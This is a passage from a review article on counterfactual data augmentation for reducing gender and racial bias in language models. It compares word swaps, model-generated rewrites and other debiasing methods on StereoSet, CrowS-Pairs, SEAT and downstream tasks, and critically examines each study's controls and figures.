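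The difference in language modelling is much larger. Plain CDA lowered this score by 11.5 points for BERT and 7.9 for GPT-2, while Context-CDA lowered it by 1.2 and 2.2. This accounts for most of the gain in the combined score, icat. BERT's icat was 56.7 with plain CDA and 66.5 with Context-CDA, and the better stereotype score alone would have raised it only to 57.8.

For DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), T5 and Llama-3.2-1B, the paper shows the results only in charts. It reports that all three had better language modelling and combined scores with Context-CDA than with plain CDA, and that T5 improved clearly on CrowS-Pairs. In BERT and DistilBERT, Context-CDA did better than plain CDA on bias only after about 75 to 85 passes through the training text. Training for so many passes may also explain some of the decline in language modelling under plain CDA.

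The rewrites made little difference to bias in practical tasks. After further training on Bias-in-Bios and on a natural language inference test, models treated with Context-CDA had about the same gender gaps as those treated with plain CDA. Only BERT's result on a sentence similarity task was better. Context-CDA gave higher accuracy on QNLI and equal or slightly higher accuracy on two other language tasks.

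Parihar and colleagues also counted the male and female words among GPT-2's most probable next words. For each StereoSet context, they took the 20 most probable words from a list of about 200 gendered ones. The most common split was 7 male and 13 female words for the untreated model, and 8 and 12 after either treatment. By this count the untreated model leaned towards female words, although the paper describes the change as a reduced skew towards male words.

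### Rewriting and filtering were never tested apart

Context-CDA differs from plain CDA in both the rewriting and the filtering, and the experiments don't separate their effects. The only relevant comparison is between filters that remove 20%, 30% and 40% of the rewrites. Removing 30% gave the best language modelling and combined scores, although BERT's stereotype score was worse at that setting. The researchers didn't test the rewrites without a filter, or the filter on plain swaps. They also chose 30% using the same benchmarks on which they report results, which gives their method a slight advantage.

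A third explanation is that Llama's text is good training material even without the gender swaps. Testing this would require a model trained on rewrites of the original, unswapped sentences. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* that researchers often compare a debiased model directly with the pretrained one and so overlook the effect of further training on any text. The comparison between Context-CDA and the untreated models has this problem too.

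### LGSA and the smaller gap from a pronoun swap

*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* uses GPT-4 for the whole rewriting task. It prompts GPT-4 to write two versions of each sentence that change the gender, keep the label, add no facts and avoid stereotypes. Programs then check the gender and label, discard toxic text and remove near-duplicates, and people review about 5% of the accepted versions.

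The experiment was far simpler than this procedure. A classifier used weighted word counts to predict whether a short sentence from Winogender mentions "cash".

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 96.7% | 98.6% | 91.3% | 7.2 |
| With pronoun swaps | 95.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 0.7 |
| With GPT-4's copies | 99.1% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 1.9 |

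The swap left a smaller gap between men and women, but GPT-4's copies gave higher accuracy for both, so someone who cares most about the worse-off group would prefer them. GPT-4's copies also reversed the gap, so accuracy is now higher for women.

The higher accuracy may come from an easier test. If every sentence is about a man or a woman, the figures imply that about 74% of the first classifier's test sentences were about men, but only about 47% of the third's. The three classifiers therefore seem to have been tested on different sentences, and the third one's test set may have included GPT-4's own sentences. The paper also doesn't report how many sentences mention cash, and if few do, a classifier that always answers "no" would score well too. The experiment gives no good reason to think that the generator is fairer than the swap.

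### Natural sentences can restore the stereotype

More generally, the paper's example rewrites show that a natural-sounding sentence can preserve gender associations. One original describes bridesmaids who help a bride zip up her wedding dress. The word swap produces groomsmen who help a man zip up "his wedding dress", whereas GPT-4 has them help him fasten his tie. GPT-4's sentence is more natural, but it leaves wedding dresses with women and adds a tie for the man. If the purpose is to balance which words occur with each gender, the word swap's odd sentence is more useful.

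Another original text describes a female obstetrician and her patient, a woman in her third trimester. The swap makes both of them male, which produces a pregnant man. GPT-4 avoids this error by writing "the pregnant patient", but it also removes the pronoun that revealed the doctor's gender. A good copy would have made the obstetrician a man and kept the patient a woman.

Prompting a model for plausible text therefore works against the aim of CDA, because the model's output reflects the associations it has learned about what is plausible. The tie and the pregnancy are harmless examples, but Avitan and colleagues' embedding method made a harmful change when it turned a doctor into a nurse.

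### CoBA: taking a text apart and rebuilding it

In *COBA*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) combine a gender swap with a label-flipping edit. Their system, CoBA (counterbias augmentation), first uses GPT-4o-mini to break a text into triples of subject, relation and object. For example, "I love In-N-Out. Their burger feels incredibly fresh" becomes (I, love, In-N-Out) and (their burger, feels, incredibly fresh).

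Five classifiers trained on the original data then each pick the five words that matter most to their prediction. CoBA treats the words that most classifiers agree on as the real reasons for the label, and the others as spurious cues. In a review of a film about Nancy Drew, for example, BERT relied most on the name "Nancy", while other models picked different words. GPT-4o-mini flips the label by changing the triples that contain the real reasons, and leaves those with spurious cues alone. CoBA also swaps gendered words using a list, shuffles the remaining triples and deletes a few. Finally, GPT-4o-mini turns the triples back into text.

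The vote can fail when a spurious cue is strong in the training data, because all five classifiers may learn it and CoBA would then treat it as a real reason. CoBA therefore handles gender separately, by adding known gendered words to the list of spurious cues.

To measure gender bias, Jin and colleagues trained BERT further on IMDb film reviews with and without CoBA's copies:

| Model | StereoSet (50 is ideal) | CrowS-Pairs (50 is ideal) |
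|---|---|---|
| BERT, no further training | 57.8 | 59.0 |
| Trained on the original reviews | 58.6 | 59.7 |
| Trained with gendered words masked | 56.5 | 60.8 |
| Trained with random phrases masked | 54.5 | 58.0 |
| Trained with CoBA's copies | 51.4 | 52.0 |

The second row is the control that Context-CDA lacked, and it shows that training on film reviews did not itself reduce the bias. CoBA's improvement of more than seven points on both benchmarks is large. But the table has no row for a plain word swap, the part of CoBA most directly aimed at gender, so the benefit of the triples is unknown.

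Swapping gender and flipping the label in the same copy preserves any association between the two, so a classifier can still learn it. Let g be +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and let y be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The copy has −g and −y, whose product is also gy. If women appeared mostly in positive reviews, they still do after augmentation. Changing only one of the two would cancel the association. For a language model, the copies balance how often each gender appears with the words that CoBA leaves unchanged, but not with the praise and criticism that it reverses.

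Jin and colleagues also report that BERT's accuracy on IMDb rose from 91.5% to 95.4%, compared with 92.8% for *AutoCAD*. They then tested versions of the system with parts removed. Shuffling without the gender swap gave 95.7%, and the gender swap without shuffling gave 92.9%, which was worse than rebuilding the triples unchanged (94.9%). They didn't measure bias for these variants.

Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 87.2% on the reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' workers had edited. The baseline in this newer experiment was unusually weak, since Kaushik and colleagues' own BERT, trained on 19,000 unedited reviews, had scored 88.3% on such edited reviews.

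The copies can also be inconsistent. In one review, CoBA changed the verdict from "not great" to "great" but kept the complaint that "the timeline is screwed up". If Joshi and He are right about incomplete edits, this teaches a classifier to ignore a valid reason for disliking a film. In another text, CoBA changed a woman who talks to her boyfriend into a man who talks to his boyfriend, which also changed the person's sexual orientation. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that triples lose nuance and that they didn't check how accurately GPT-4o-mini takes texts apart and rebuilds them.

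### Altered meaning and a recognisable style

Other work with prompted rewriters has found further errors. *RATE* (2024) uses rewrites to study reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It found that the rewriting model often answered questions instead of rewriting them. When asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the model described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), which studies label-flipping edits in several languages, reports that models often changed too little to flip the label and sometimes wrote English when asked for Arabic or Swahili.

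Rewriting also changes style in ways that relate to gender. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used classifiers to predict authors' traits from texts before and after GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 3 rewrote them. After rewriting, the predictions shifted slightly towards male authors (0.37 standard deviations) and much more towards Democrats (1.35).

If a language model's rewrites have a recognisable style, they could undermine the balance that CDA is meant to create. Suppose people wrote 100 sentences about nurses, 90 of them with "she", and a language model writes the 100 copies, 90 of them with "he". The pronouns are even overall, but a model trained on this text that can distinguish the two styles can reach a lower loss by predicting "she" 90% of the time in human writing and "he" 90% of the time in generated writing. It would then keep its old bias on human writing.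 A word swap doesn't have this problem because its copies have the same style as the originals. Having the language model rewrite the originals too would also remove the difference in style. The evaluations of Context-CDA, LGSA and CoBA don't test whether models keep their bias in this way.

### Tests of inherited bias

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test of whether a generator passes on its own bias, in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write new biographies for six professions, mixed these with real ones from Bias-in-Bios and trained the same model on the mixture. Generated texts made up between 5% and 50% of the data. The model became better at recognising the professions of men and worse at recognising those of women. It also recommended higher salaries for both men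 and women, but the increase was usually larger for men.

This is indirect evidence about rewriting, because the biographies were new texts and most of the prompts deliberately asked for biased ones. When the prompts were neutral and contained no gender cues, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect. Yet when the researchers repeatedly trained the model on equal amounts of real text and text generated from these neutral prompts, the salary gap widened in men's favour and accuracy fell for both genders. Including more women in the data was therefore not enough to prevent bias.

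The direction of the bias also depends on the generator. In a larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini, training on generated biographies raised the salaries recommended for women, lowered those for men and reduced the share of men recommended for hiring. Li and colleagues suggest that this may result from the model's alignment training, which teaches it to be fair and inclusive. That would fit the shift towards women that Gadhia and colleagues found after post-training. Anyone who uses a prompted rewriter would therefore need to test that particular model.

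Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, compared counterfactual copies made by prompting a language model with copies made by simpler methods. They started from 2,649 Dutch posts that mention a social group and replaced the group in three ways. The first used a dictionary to swap in other groups of the same kind and part of speech. The second swapped in groups from a list and filtered the results with Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' GPT-2 filter. The third prompted a language model to make the replacement, with or without the list.

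The simpler methods made obvious mistakes. The dictionary turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina", and GPT-2 accepted adjectives with the wrong ending. The prompted model's copies were closer to correct Dutch, but only training on the other two kinds made the classifier fairer. The paper's summary gives the prompted copies a much lower F1 score, 0.61 compared with 0.79. The gap seems to come from a difference in averaging, because the mean of the paper's per-class F1 scores is between 0.61 and 0.63 for every method, including no augmentation.

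One way to limit these risks is to use the language model for less. Görge and colleagues still define the groups with word lists, and they use language models only for narrow tasks whose results people can easily check or that follow rules from sociolinguistics. This made the copies more accurate in grammar and content. But training models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the resulting data did not consistently improve their scores on bias benchmarks.

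## The same small model pretrained on swapped and on rewritten text

Pretraining BERT once takes more than 500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), so few researchers can pretrain the same model on several versions of a text. Trhlik and colleagues used a much smaller corpus, which reduced each run to about 30 GPU-hours. They pretrained the same BERT-like model separately on the original corpus, a version with word swaps, and a version rewritten by the perturber of Qian and colleagues.

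### A corpus of 100 million words

The corpus comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train good language models on about as many words as a 13-year-old may have encountered. The corpus includes transcripts of adults talking to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles.

BERT's own training corpus is no longer available, so Trhlik and colleagues rebuilt it from Wikipedia and online books to compare it with the small corpus. Male words outnumber female words in both, by 2.07% to 1.03% of all words in the small corpus and by 1.83% to 1.30% in the rebuilt one. The gap is wider in the small corpus, so a gender swap has more to correct there. The small corpus is also more toxic, despite its focus on children. An automatic classifier flagged 3.1% of its sentences, compared with just under 1% in the rebuilt corpus.

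The main model, LTG-Baseline, makes 20 passes over the small corpus during training. The researchers also tested LTG-BERT, a version that makes 1,500 passes and takes about as much compute to train as BERT.

They measured bias by averaging the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores, and performance by averaging two tests of grammar and one of basic world knowledge. Models that performed better were also more biased, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine models from the BabyLM competition and 0.75 across 16 standard models. Anything that merely slows a model's learning may therefore make it look less biased.

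### How closely the small model follows BERT

To check whether the small model could stand in for BERT, the researchers applied the same bias-reduction methods to both. Some methods edit a trained model's internal representations, while others train the model further, for example on swapped text. For each method, the researchers recorded how much the bias and performance scores changed.

They compared these changes using canonical correlation, which combines each model's two changes into one weighted sum and chooses the weights that make the two models' sums correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was 0.981 between BERT and LTG-Baseline, but only 0.796 between BERT and LTG-BERT. LTG-Baseline, which takes less compute to train, was thus the better stand-in for BERT, probably because LTG-BERT had overfitted after 1,500 passes over its training text.

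Because the technique picks the most favourable weights, it gives high values even for unrelated data when there are few data points. The paper describes about eight variants of the methods, and eight pairs of unrelated, normally distributed changes would give about 0.68 on average. They would reach 0.981 less than 1% of the time, but would reach 0.796 more than a quarter of the time. The evidence is therefore fairly good for LTG-Baseline and weak for LTG-BERT.

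A correlation of 0.981 doesn't mean that the changes were equally large in both models. The methods were also all applied after pretraining, so the test is only indirect evidence that the small model is suitable for studying changes to pretraining text.

### Swapped copies against plain duplicates

For the rule-based version, Trhlik and colleagues added a copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, with the gender changed. This enlarged the corpus by about 59%. To avoid giving the model extra training, they compared all versions over the same 140,000 training steps. That is enough for 20 passes through the original corpus but only about 12.6 through the enlarged one, so the model trained on the enlarged corpus saw each original sentence less often.

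The paper's curves show that the model trained with swapped copies at first learned some aspects of language more slowly than the untreated model, but nearly caught up with longer training. Its bias stayed clearly lower.

As a control, the researchers duplicated the same number of randomly chosen sentences without changing them. Performance fell as much as it did with swapping, but bias fell only a little. The performance loss therefore came from repeating text, while most of the bias reduction came from changing the genders. The small reduction in bias in the control is unsurprising, since weaker models tend to score as less biased.

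They repeated the swap experiment with four random seeds and got similar curves. This is reassuring because Sellam and colleagues found wide variation between BERT models, although their test used only 60 occupations. The paper reports repeats only for the swap, so it is unclear how much chance affected the other versions.

### The corpus that the perturber rewrote

For the learned version, Trhlik and colleagues split the corpus into chunks of 128 tokens. They picked a random demographic word in each chunk and used the perturber to change the person's gender or race. If the chunk stayed the same, they tried another word. They left out age because the perturber made more mistakes with it.

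In one chunk, a parent talks to a child about what Catherine is going to wear and points out that she has a ladybug. The perturber changed "Catherine" to "Cameron" and "she" to "he", and left the ladybug unchanged.

The perturber changed 84.9% of the chunks:

| Change | Share of all chunks |
|---|---|
| Gender, to non-binary | 27.9% |
| Gender, to woman | 26.8% |
| Gender, to man | 24.2% |
| Race, to any of six groups | 5.9% |

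The model pretrained on rewritten text was less biased than the one pretrained on swapped text, and it performed slightly better than the one pretrained on the original corpus. This is the most direct evidence so far that a learned generator can produce a less biased language model than a word list can. The researchers suggest that the perturber did better because its text was more varied and it covered more attributes.

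### What else differed between the two versions

If the explanation is variety of wording, a generator has a real advantage over rules, but if it is coverage, a longer word list might do as well.

Coverage could matter a lot because only about a sixth of the CrowS-Pairs items concern gender, and about twice as many concern race. The perturber changed race in only 5.9% of chunks, but that may be around half of the chunks that mention race. By the study's counts, terms for Black, white and Asian people make up about 0.1% of the words, so at most one chunk in eight contains such a term. When the researchers trained the finished models further on text with swapped racial terms, bias also fell, though less than with gender swaps.

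The swap added copies to the corpus, while the perturber replaced the original text and kept the corpus the same size. The control showed that repetition slows learning, so some of the perturber's higher performance probably comes from avoiding repetition. Pretraining on a corpus in which word swaps replace the originals, as in counterfactual data substitution, would test this explanation. Trhlik and colleagues tried substitution only as further training for finished models.

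About a third of the perturber's gender changes were to non-binary, which the swap never produced. These changes make gendered text rarer, which weakens associations with both men and women.

Finally, the perturber is a language model that learned from far more text than the small corpus contains. The researchers suggest that it improved the word order of some poorly written sentences. Rewriting can also help performance without changing anyone's gender or race. In another of their experiments, Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the 3.4% of sentences that classifiers had flagged as toxic or hateful. Performance rose slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because Llama introduced its own biases.

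Deleting the flagged sentences instead of rewriting them reduced bias significantly but also lowered performance somewhat. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance by the same amount but reduced bias less. Removing the flagged sentences therefore worked better for reducing bias than having a model rewrite them.

A better comparison of swapping and rewriting would change the same attributes in the same passages, once with rules and once with the perturber. It would also include text that the perturber rewrote without changing the person's group.

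Another limitation is that Trhlik and colleagues measured bias only with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, because their small models understand too little language for more practical tests. Leaving out age may also explain why their result was more favourable than that of FairBERTa, whose CrowS-Pairs scores did not improve.

### Does the effect depend on model size?

Two experiments with larger models agree that changing pronouns during pretraining reduces gender bias, but they disagree about how the effect changes with size.

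The *Pythia* experiment used four models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the last 7% of training, the researchers replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones, but not the reverse. Bias on WinoBias fell at every size. The effect was greater in larger models, and the largest went from favouring stereotypical answers to favouring anti-stereotypical ones. The researchers suggest that larger models learn the relationships between pronouns and occupations more thoroughly, so changes to the text affect them more.

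Nadkarni and colleagues found the opposite. Changing pronouns reduced bias more in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 7 billion. But the smaller model started with more bias and trained on the altered text for 500 steps rather than 150, so the two results are hard to compare.

A small model can probably show whether an intervention is promising, but these results give little reason to trust its estimate of the size of the effect. Trhlik and colleagues likewise recommend small models for exploration and say that researchers must confirm the results on larger ones.

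### Swapped text at full size

Webster and colleagues had already pretrained full-size models on swapped text in 2020 and tested them on practical tasks that the small models can't handle. They used the word pairs of Zhao and colleagues to add altered copies of Wikipedia sentences. They then trained the large versions of BERT and ALBERT from scratch. The large BERT has 334 million parameters, while the large ALBERT, a related design that reuses the same weights in several layers, has only 18 million.

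In the table, zero means no measured bias. The first two rows are correlations with the real share of women in each job, the third is the slope for true positive rates, and the last is the number of gender-dependent completions for names. The ± values are standard deviations over five repeats of the task training.

| Measure | BERT, public model | BERT, swapped copies | ALBERT, public model | ALBERT, swapped copies |
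|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.12 ± 0.12 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.21 | 0.64 ± 0.06 | 0.20 ± 0.05 |
| Biographies | 0.29 ± 0.03 | 0.32 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.02 | 0.38 ± 0.03 |
| Names | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

The swap helped both models on coreference and sentence similarity but neither on biographies, and ALBERT's score for names got worse. BERT averaged a nearly perfect 0.06 on sentence similarity with a standard deviation of 0.21, so individual models could still be noticeably biased in either direction. Accuracy on the three tasks stayed within about one percentage point of the public models'.

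Webster and colleagues compared their models with public ones and had no control trained on duplicated text, so some of the difference could come from other features of the training. The small-model control makes it unlikely that duplication explains most of the difference. Sellam and colleagues also confirmed the improvement on coreference with 25 repeats.

Dropout can also reduce bias, and it needs no word list. It randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network relies less on any single association. When Webster and colleagues trained the public BERT further with more dropout than usual, its coreference correlation fell to 0.10 and its score for names to 0.7, both much better than with the swap. However, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.88 on coreference and from 0.89 to 0.82 on sentence similarity. In ALBERT, the swap did better than dropout on both tasks' bias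 measures, with almost no difference in accuracy.

### Whether fine-tuning brings the bias back

A model pretrained on balanced text can relearn stereotypes from the data for a particular task. Webster and colleagues measured this effect as BERT learned the sentence similarity task. Gender bias rose along with accuracy, but it rose less in the model pretrained with swapped copies.

They also froze some of BERT's 24 layers during fine-tuning, so that only the others could change. However many layers they froze, the model with swapped copies remained less biased than the public model and was about as accurate. Its advantage therefore didn't depend on freezing the pretrained weights.

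Later papers disagree about how far this holds. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reduced a model's bias while training it on one task, then trained it on another without reducing bias again. It tested hate speech, toxicity, occupations and coreference, and concluded that the benefit could carry over. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found that reducing bias in the pretrained model may not help after fine-tuning, and that selecting better task data is more promising. But pretraining still mattered in their experiments, because changing only how often words occurred together in the task data was ineffective in a pretrained model.

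Webster and colleagues' results may differ between sentence similarity and biographies because a model can relearn the association between gender and occupation while it learns the biography task. The biographies pair each occupation with descriptions of real men and women, whereas a model would probably learn little about which jobs men and women do from the sentence similarity data.

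## Independent tests of augmented models

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) proposed no new method in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. They applied CDA and four other bias-reduction methods to BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and scored the models on SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. CDA had small and inconsistent effects.

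### CDA against four other methods

For CDA, Meade and colleagues took a tenth of English Wikipedia, added swapped copies using the word pairs of Zhao and colleagues, and trained each finished model on the result for 2,000 steps. They compared this with:

- Dropout, which trains the model for the same number of steps on Wikipedia text without swaps, at a higher dropout rate than usual.
- INLP (iterative nullspace projection), which trains a simple classifier to recognise gender from the model's representations, removes the information that the classifier used, and repeats this many times.
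- SentenceDebias, which finds the main directions in which the representations of a sentence and its gender-swapped version differ, and subtracts them.
- Self-Debias, which leaves the model unchanged. It prompts the model to write discriminatory text, notes which words become likely, and makes those words less probable in the real output.

The table shows the results for gender. The ideal value is 0 for SEAT and 50 for the other two measures. SEAT doesn't apply to Self-Debias, which never alters the model's representations.

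| Treatment | BERT, SEAT | BERT, StereoSet | BERT, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2, SEAT | GPT-2, StereoSet | GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.25 | 0.113 | 62.65 | 56.87 |
| CDA | 0.722 | 59.61 | 56.11 | 0.480 | 64.02 | 56.87 |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 60.66 | 55.34 | 0.476 | 63.35 | 57.63 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 57.25 | 51.15 | 0.119 | 60.17 | 53.44 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 59.37 | 52.29 | 0.251 | 56.05 | 56.11 |
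| Self-Debias | – | 59.34 | 52.29 | – | 60.84 | 56.11 |

In BERT, CDA lowered the StereoSet score by less than a point, changed the CrowS-Pairs result by three of the 262 gender pairs, and made the SEAT result worse. It improved none of the scores in GPT-2. INLP, SentenceDebias and Self-Debias each did better than CDA on every applicable measure in the table. CDA worked better on RoBERTa, where it lowered the StereoSet score from 66.3 to 64.4 and the CrowS-Pairs score from 60.2 to 56.3.

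Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest method because it also worked fairly consistently for race and religion. But it only affects the text a model generates, so it doesn't help anyone build a fairer classifier on top of the model.

### Extra training without any swaps

The dropout models also serve as a rough control for CDA, since they had the same amount of extra training without the swapped words. For race and religion, the two treatments compare as follows:

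| Measure | BERT, untreated | BERT, CDA | BERT, dropout | GPT-2, untreated | GPT-2, CDA | GPT-2, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, SEAT | 0.620 | 0.569 | 0.554 | 0.448 | 0.139 | 0.162 |
| Race, StereoSet | 57.03 | 56.73 | 57.07 | 58.90 | 57.31 | 57.50 |
| Race, CrowS-Pairs | 62.33 | 56.70 | 59.03 | 59.69 | 60.66 | 60.47 |
| Religion, SEAT | 0.492 | 0.339 | 0.377 | 0.376 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
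| Religion, StereoSet | 59.70 | 58.37 | 59.13 | 63.26 | 63.55 | 64.17 |
| Religion, CrowS-Pairs | 62.86 | 60.00 | 55.24 | 62.86 | 51.43 | 52.38 |

After CDA, GPT-2 showed almost no religious bias on CrowS-Pairs, but the dropout model, which was trained without swapped words, did nearly as well, differing by one of the 105 religion pairs. The two GPT-2 models score within about a point of each other on every StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure, and their SEAT scores are also close. Most of the change in GPT-2's scores therefore seems to come from further training on Wikipedia.

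The best result for the swap itself is BERT's improvement on the race part of CrowS-Pairs, where CDA moved 29 pairs away from the stereotype and dropout moved 17. The word lists for race were crude, with only six groups of three words, such as "black", "caucasian" and "asian" or "africa", "america" and "china", so a better racial swap might have moved more pairs.

Dropout is an imperfect control because it can change bias by itself, as Webster and colleagues found. Ordinary training on the same unswapped text would have been a better comparison. Still, Meade and colleagues repeated the CDA and dropout training three times, which most studies of CDA have not done. The average StereoSet scores for gender were:

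| Model | Untreated | CDA | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.28 | 59.45 ± 0.16 | 60.27 ± 0.55 |
| ALBERT | 59.93 | 56.86 ± 1.39 | 57.35 ± 0.91 |
| RoBERTa | 66.32 | 63.99 ± 0.41 | 66.24 ± 0.08 |
| GPT-2 | 62.65 | 64.02 ± 0.26 | 63.06 ± 0.26 |

In RoBERTa, swapped text lowered the score by about two points more than dropout did. The effect was smaller in BERT, too small to distinguish from chance in ALBERT, and in the wrong direction in GPT-2.

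These results don't contradict the larger effects in the pretraining experiments. Trhlik and colleagues found that swapped copies reduced bias much more than plain duplicates, but they trained their model on the swapped text from the beginning. Sellam and colleagues started with already pretrained models, but trained them for 50,000 steps, 25 times as many as Meade and colleagues. A short period of training on swapped text may be too little to undo what a model learned in pretraining.

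### The loss in language modelling

CDA slightly lowered StereoSet's language modelling score, from 84.2 to 83.1 for BERT and from 91.0 to 90.4 for GPT-2. GPT-2 worsened more clearly in perplexity, which rose from 30.2 to 35.3 on another set of Wikipedia text. BERT's equivalent of perplexity improved slightly, probably because of the extra training on Wikipedia.

ALBERT's language modelling score fell much further, from 89.8 to 77.1 with CDA. It fell by the same amount with dropout, so the swaps were probably not the cause. CDA also lowered ALBERT's stereotype score for gender from 59.9 to 55.9 in the main experiment, the largest such improvement for any of the four models. However, when these figures are combined using StereoSet's formula, ALBERT's overall score falls from about 71.9 to 68.1. Some of the apparent reduction in bias may simply be a result of worse language modelling.

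The losses were much larger when Parihar and colleagues trained a plain CDA baseline for many passes through news commentary. The amount and kind of further training can therefore affect language modelling more than swapping words does.

Performance on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, hardly changed. BERT's average fell from 77.7 to 77.5, while GPT-2's rose from 73.0 to 74.2, mostly because of a single grammar test. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn useful information that the treatment removed. If so, fine-tuning could also let a model relearn a stereotype.

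### CDA as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who propose new methods often compare them with CDA, but they don't always mean the same thing by it. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained their "CDA" models on anti-stereotypical sentences that crowdworkers had written for StereoSet, without swapping any words. They used the benchmark's test set for training and its development set for testing.

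The table shows scores before and after this treatment, where 50 is ideal.

| Model | StereoSet, all types | StereoSet, gender | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, race | CrowS-Pairs, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 62.7 → 54.3 | 65.6 → 63.7 | 59.2 → 59.5 | 62.4 → 50.3 | 72.4 → 65.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 64.3 → 52.6 | 65.3 → 67.1 | 59.2 → 59.9 | 62.2 → 58.5 | 71.4 → 71.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.2 → 47.6 | 69.8 → 52.0 | 63.0 → 58.8 | 54.7 → 54.1 | 69.5 → 71.4 |
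| Llama-3-8B | 67.7 → 55.2 | 75.3 → 69.1 | 60.3 → 40.1 | 59.1 → 55.4 | 74.3 → 51.4 |

The overall StereoSet scores improved greatly, as expected for models trained on the same kind of item. The language modelling scores also rose by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark. The gains on CrowS-Pairs varied much more. Llama-3's gender score crossed 50 and ended almost as far above or below it as it had started on the other side, although its StereoSet gender score still showed a strong preference for stereotypes. The researchers tested different saved versions on the two benchmarks, so the two results may come from different stages of training.

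Training only on anti-stereotypical sentences resembles one-sided CDA, which can also over-correct. In a separate run, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3 on equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, which is closer to two-sided CDA. This reduced the stereotype score less than their own method did, but it didn't reverse the bias.

BiasUnlearn makes stereotypical sentences less likely and anti-stereotypical ones more likely, and it penalises changes to the model's predictions on unrelated text. If the score for one type of bias drops below 50 during training, the two sets of sentences swap roles. All four models ended within two points of 50 on StereoSet overall, and their language modelling scores changed by at most 1.4 points. The near-perfect stereotype scores are less impressive than they look because the procedure steers them towards 50.

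Self-Debias had the best results in 2021 but did badly on the newer models. It lowered the language modelling score by 33 points for Mistral and 36 for Llama-3. Both ended just under 60, and random choices would score 50.

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, write that they ran their baselines with default settings and give no further details of CDA. Their CDA scores for BERT and GPT-2 on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs match those of Meade and colleagues to two decimal places, so these scores are probably not from a new test. But some of the scores for the untreated models differ, which changes the apparent effect of CDA. It seems to lower GPT-2's gender score on StereoSet from 65.58 to 64.02, whereas Meade and colleagues reported a rise from 62.65 to 64.02.

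The likely reason is that the comparison mixes two model sizes. Meade and colleagues used the small GPT-2, while Lan and colleagues list the medium one. Liu and colleagues also report an untreated score of 65.58 for the medium model. Another entry gives INLP's StereoSet score for BERT as 67.25 instead of 57.25, which makes a clear improvement look like a large setback.

Lan and colleagues also report results for Llama-2, which the 2021 survey did not cover:

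| Measure for Llama-2 | Untreated | CDA | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender | 70.6 | 64.0 | 55.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 60.3 | 58.3 | 54.1 |
| StereoSet, race | 63.0 | 67.2 | 53.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 67.6 | 71.4 | 55.6 |

On both benchmarks in this study, CDA reduced gender bias but increased racial bias. The study's own method, HEIMAT, has the model predict a person's group from a description, builds prompts that differ only in the group, and trains the model to make the same predictions for all of them. It resembles the pairing penalty of Garg and colleagues and, like that penalty, avoids writing a training text for each group.

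*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) describes CDA but doesn't test it. The paper compares its method only with other treatments, so the results can't show whether that method is better than swapping words.

### Benchmark scores and behaviour on tasks

SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are intrinsic measures, and a better score on them doesn't guarantee fairer decisions. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) compared intrinsic and extrinsic measures across hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation that held across tasks and languages.

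Webster and colleagues' results with CDA give a similar warning, since the swap helped on sentence similarity but not on real biographies.

The intrinsic measures also conflict with one another. SEAT tests showed no significant gender bias in the untreated GPT-2, although StereoSet showed a clear preference for stereotypes. Meade and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt SEAT. After CDA, three of the six SEAT tests for GPT-2 became significant, while the model's CrowS-Pairs score did not change.

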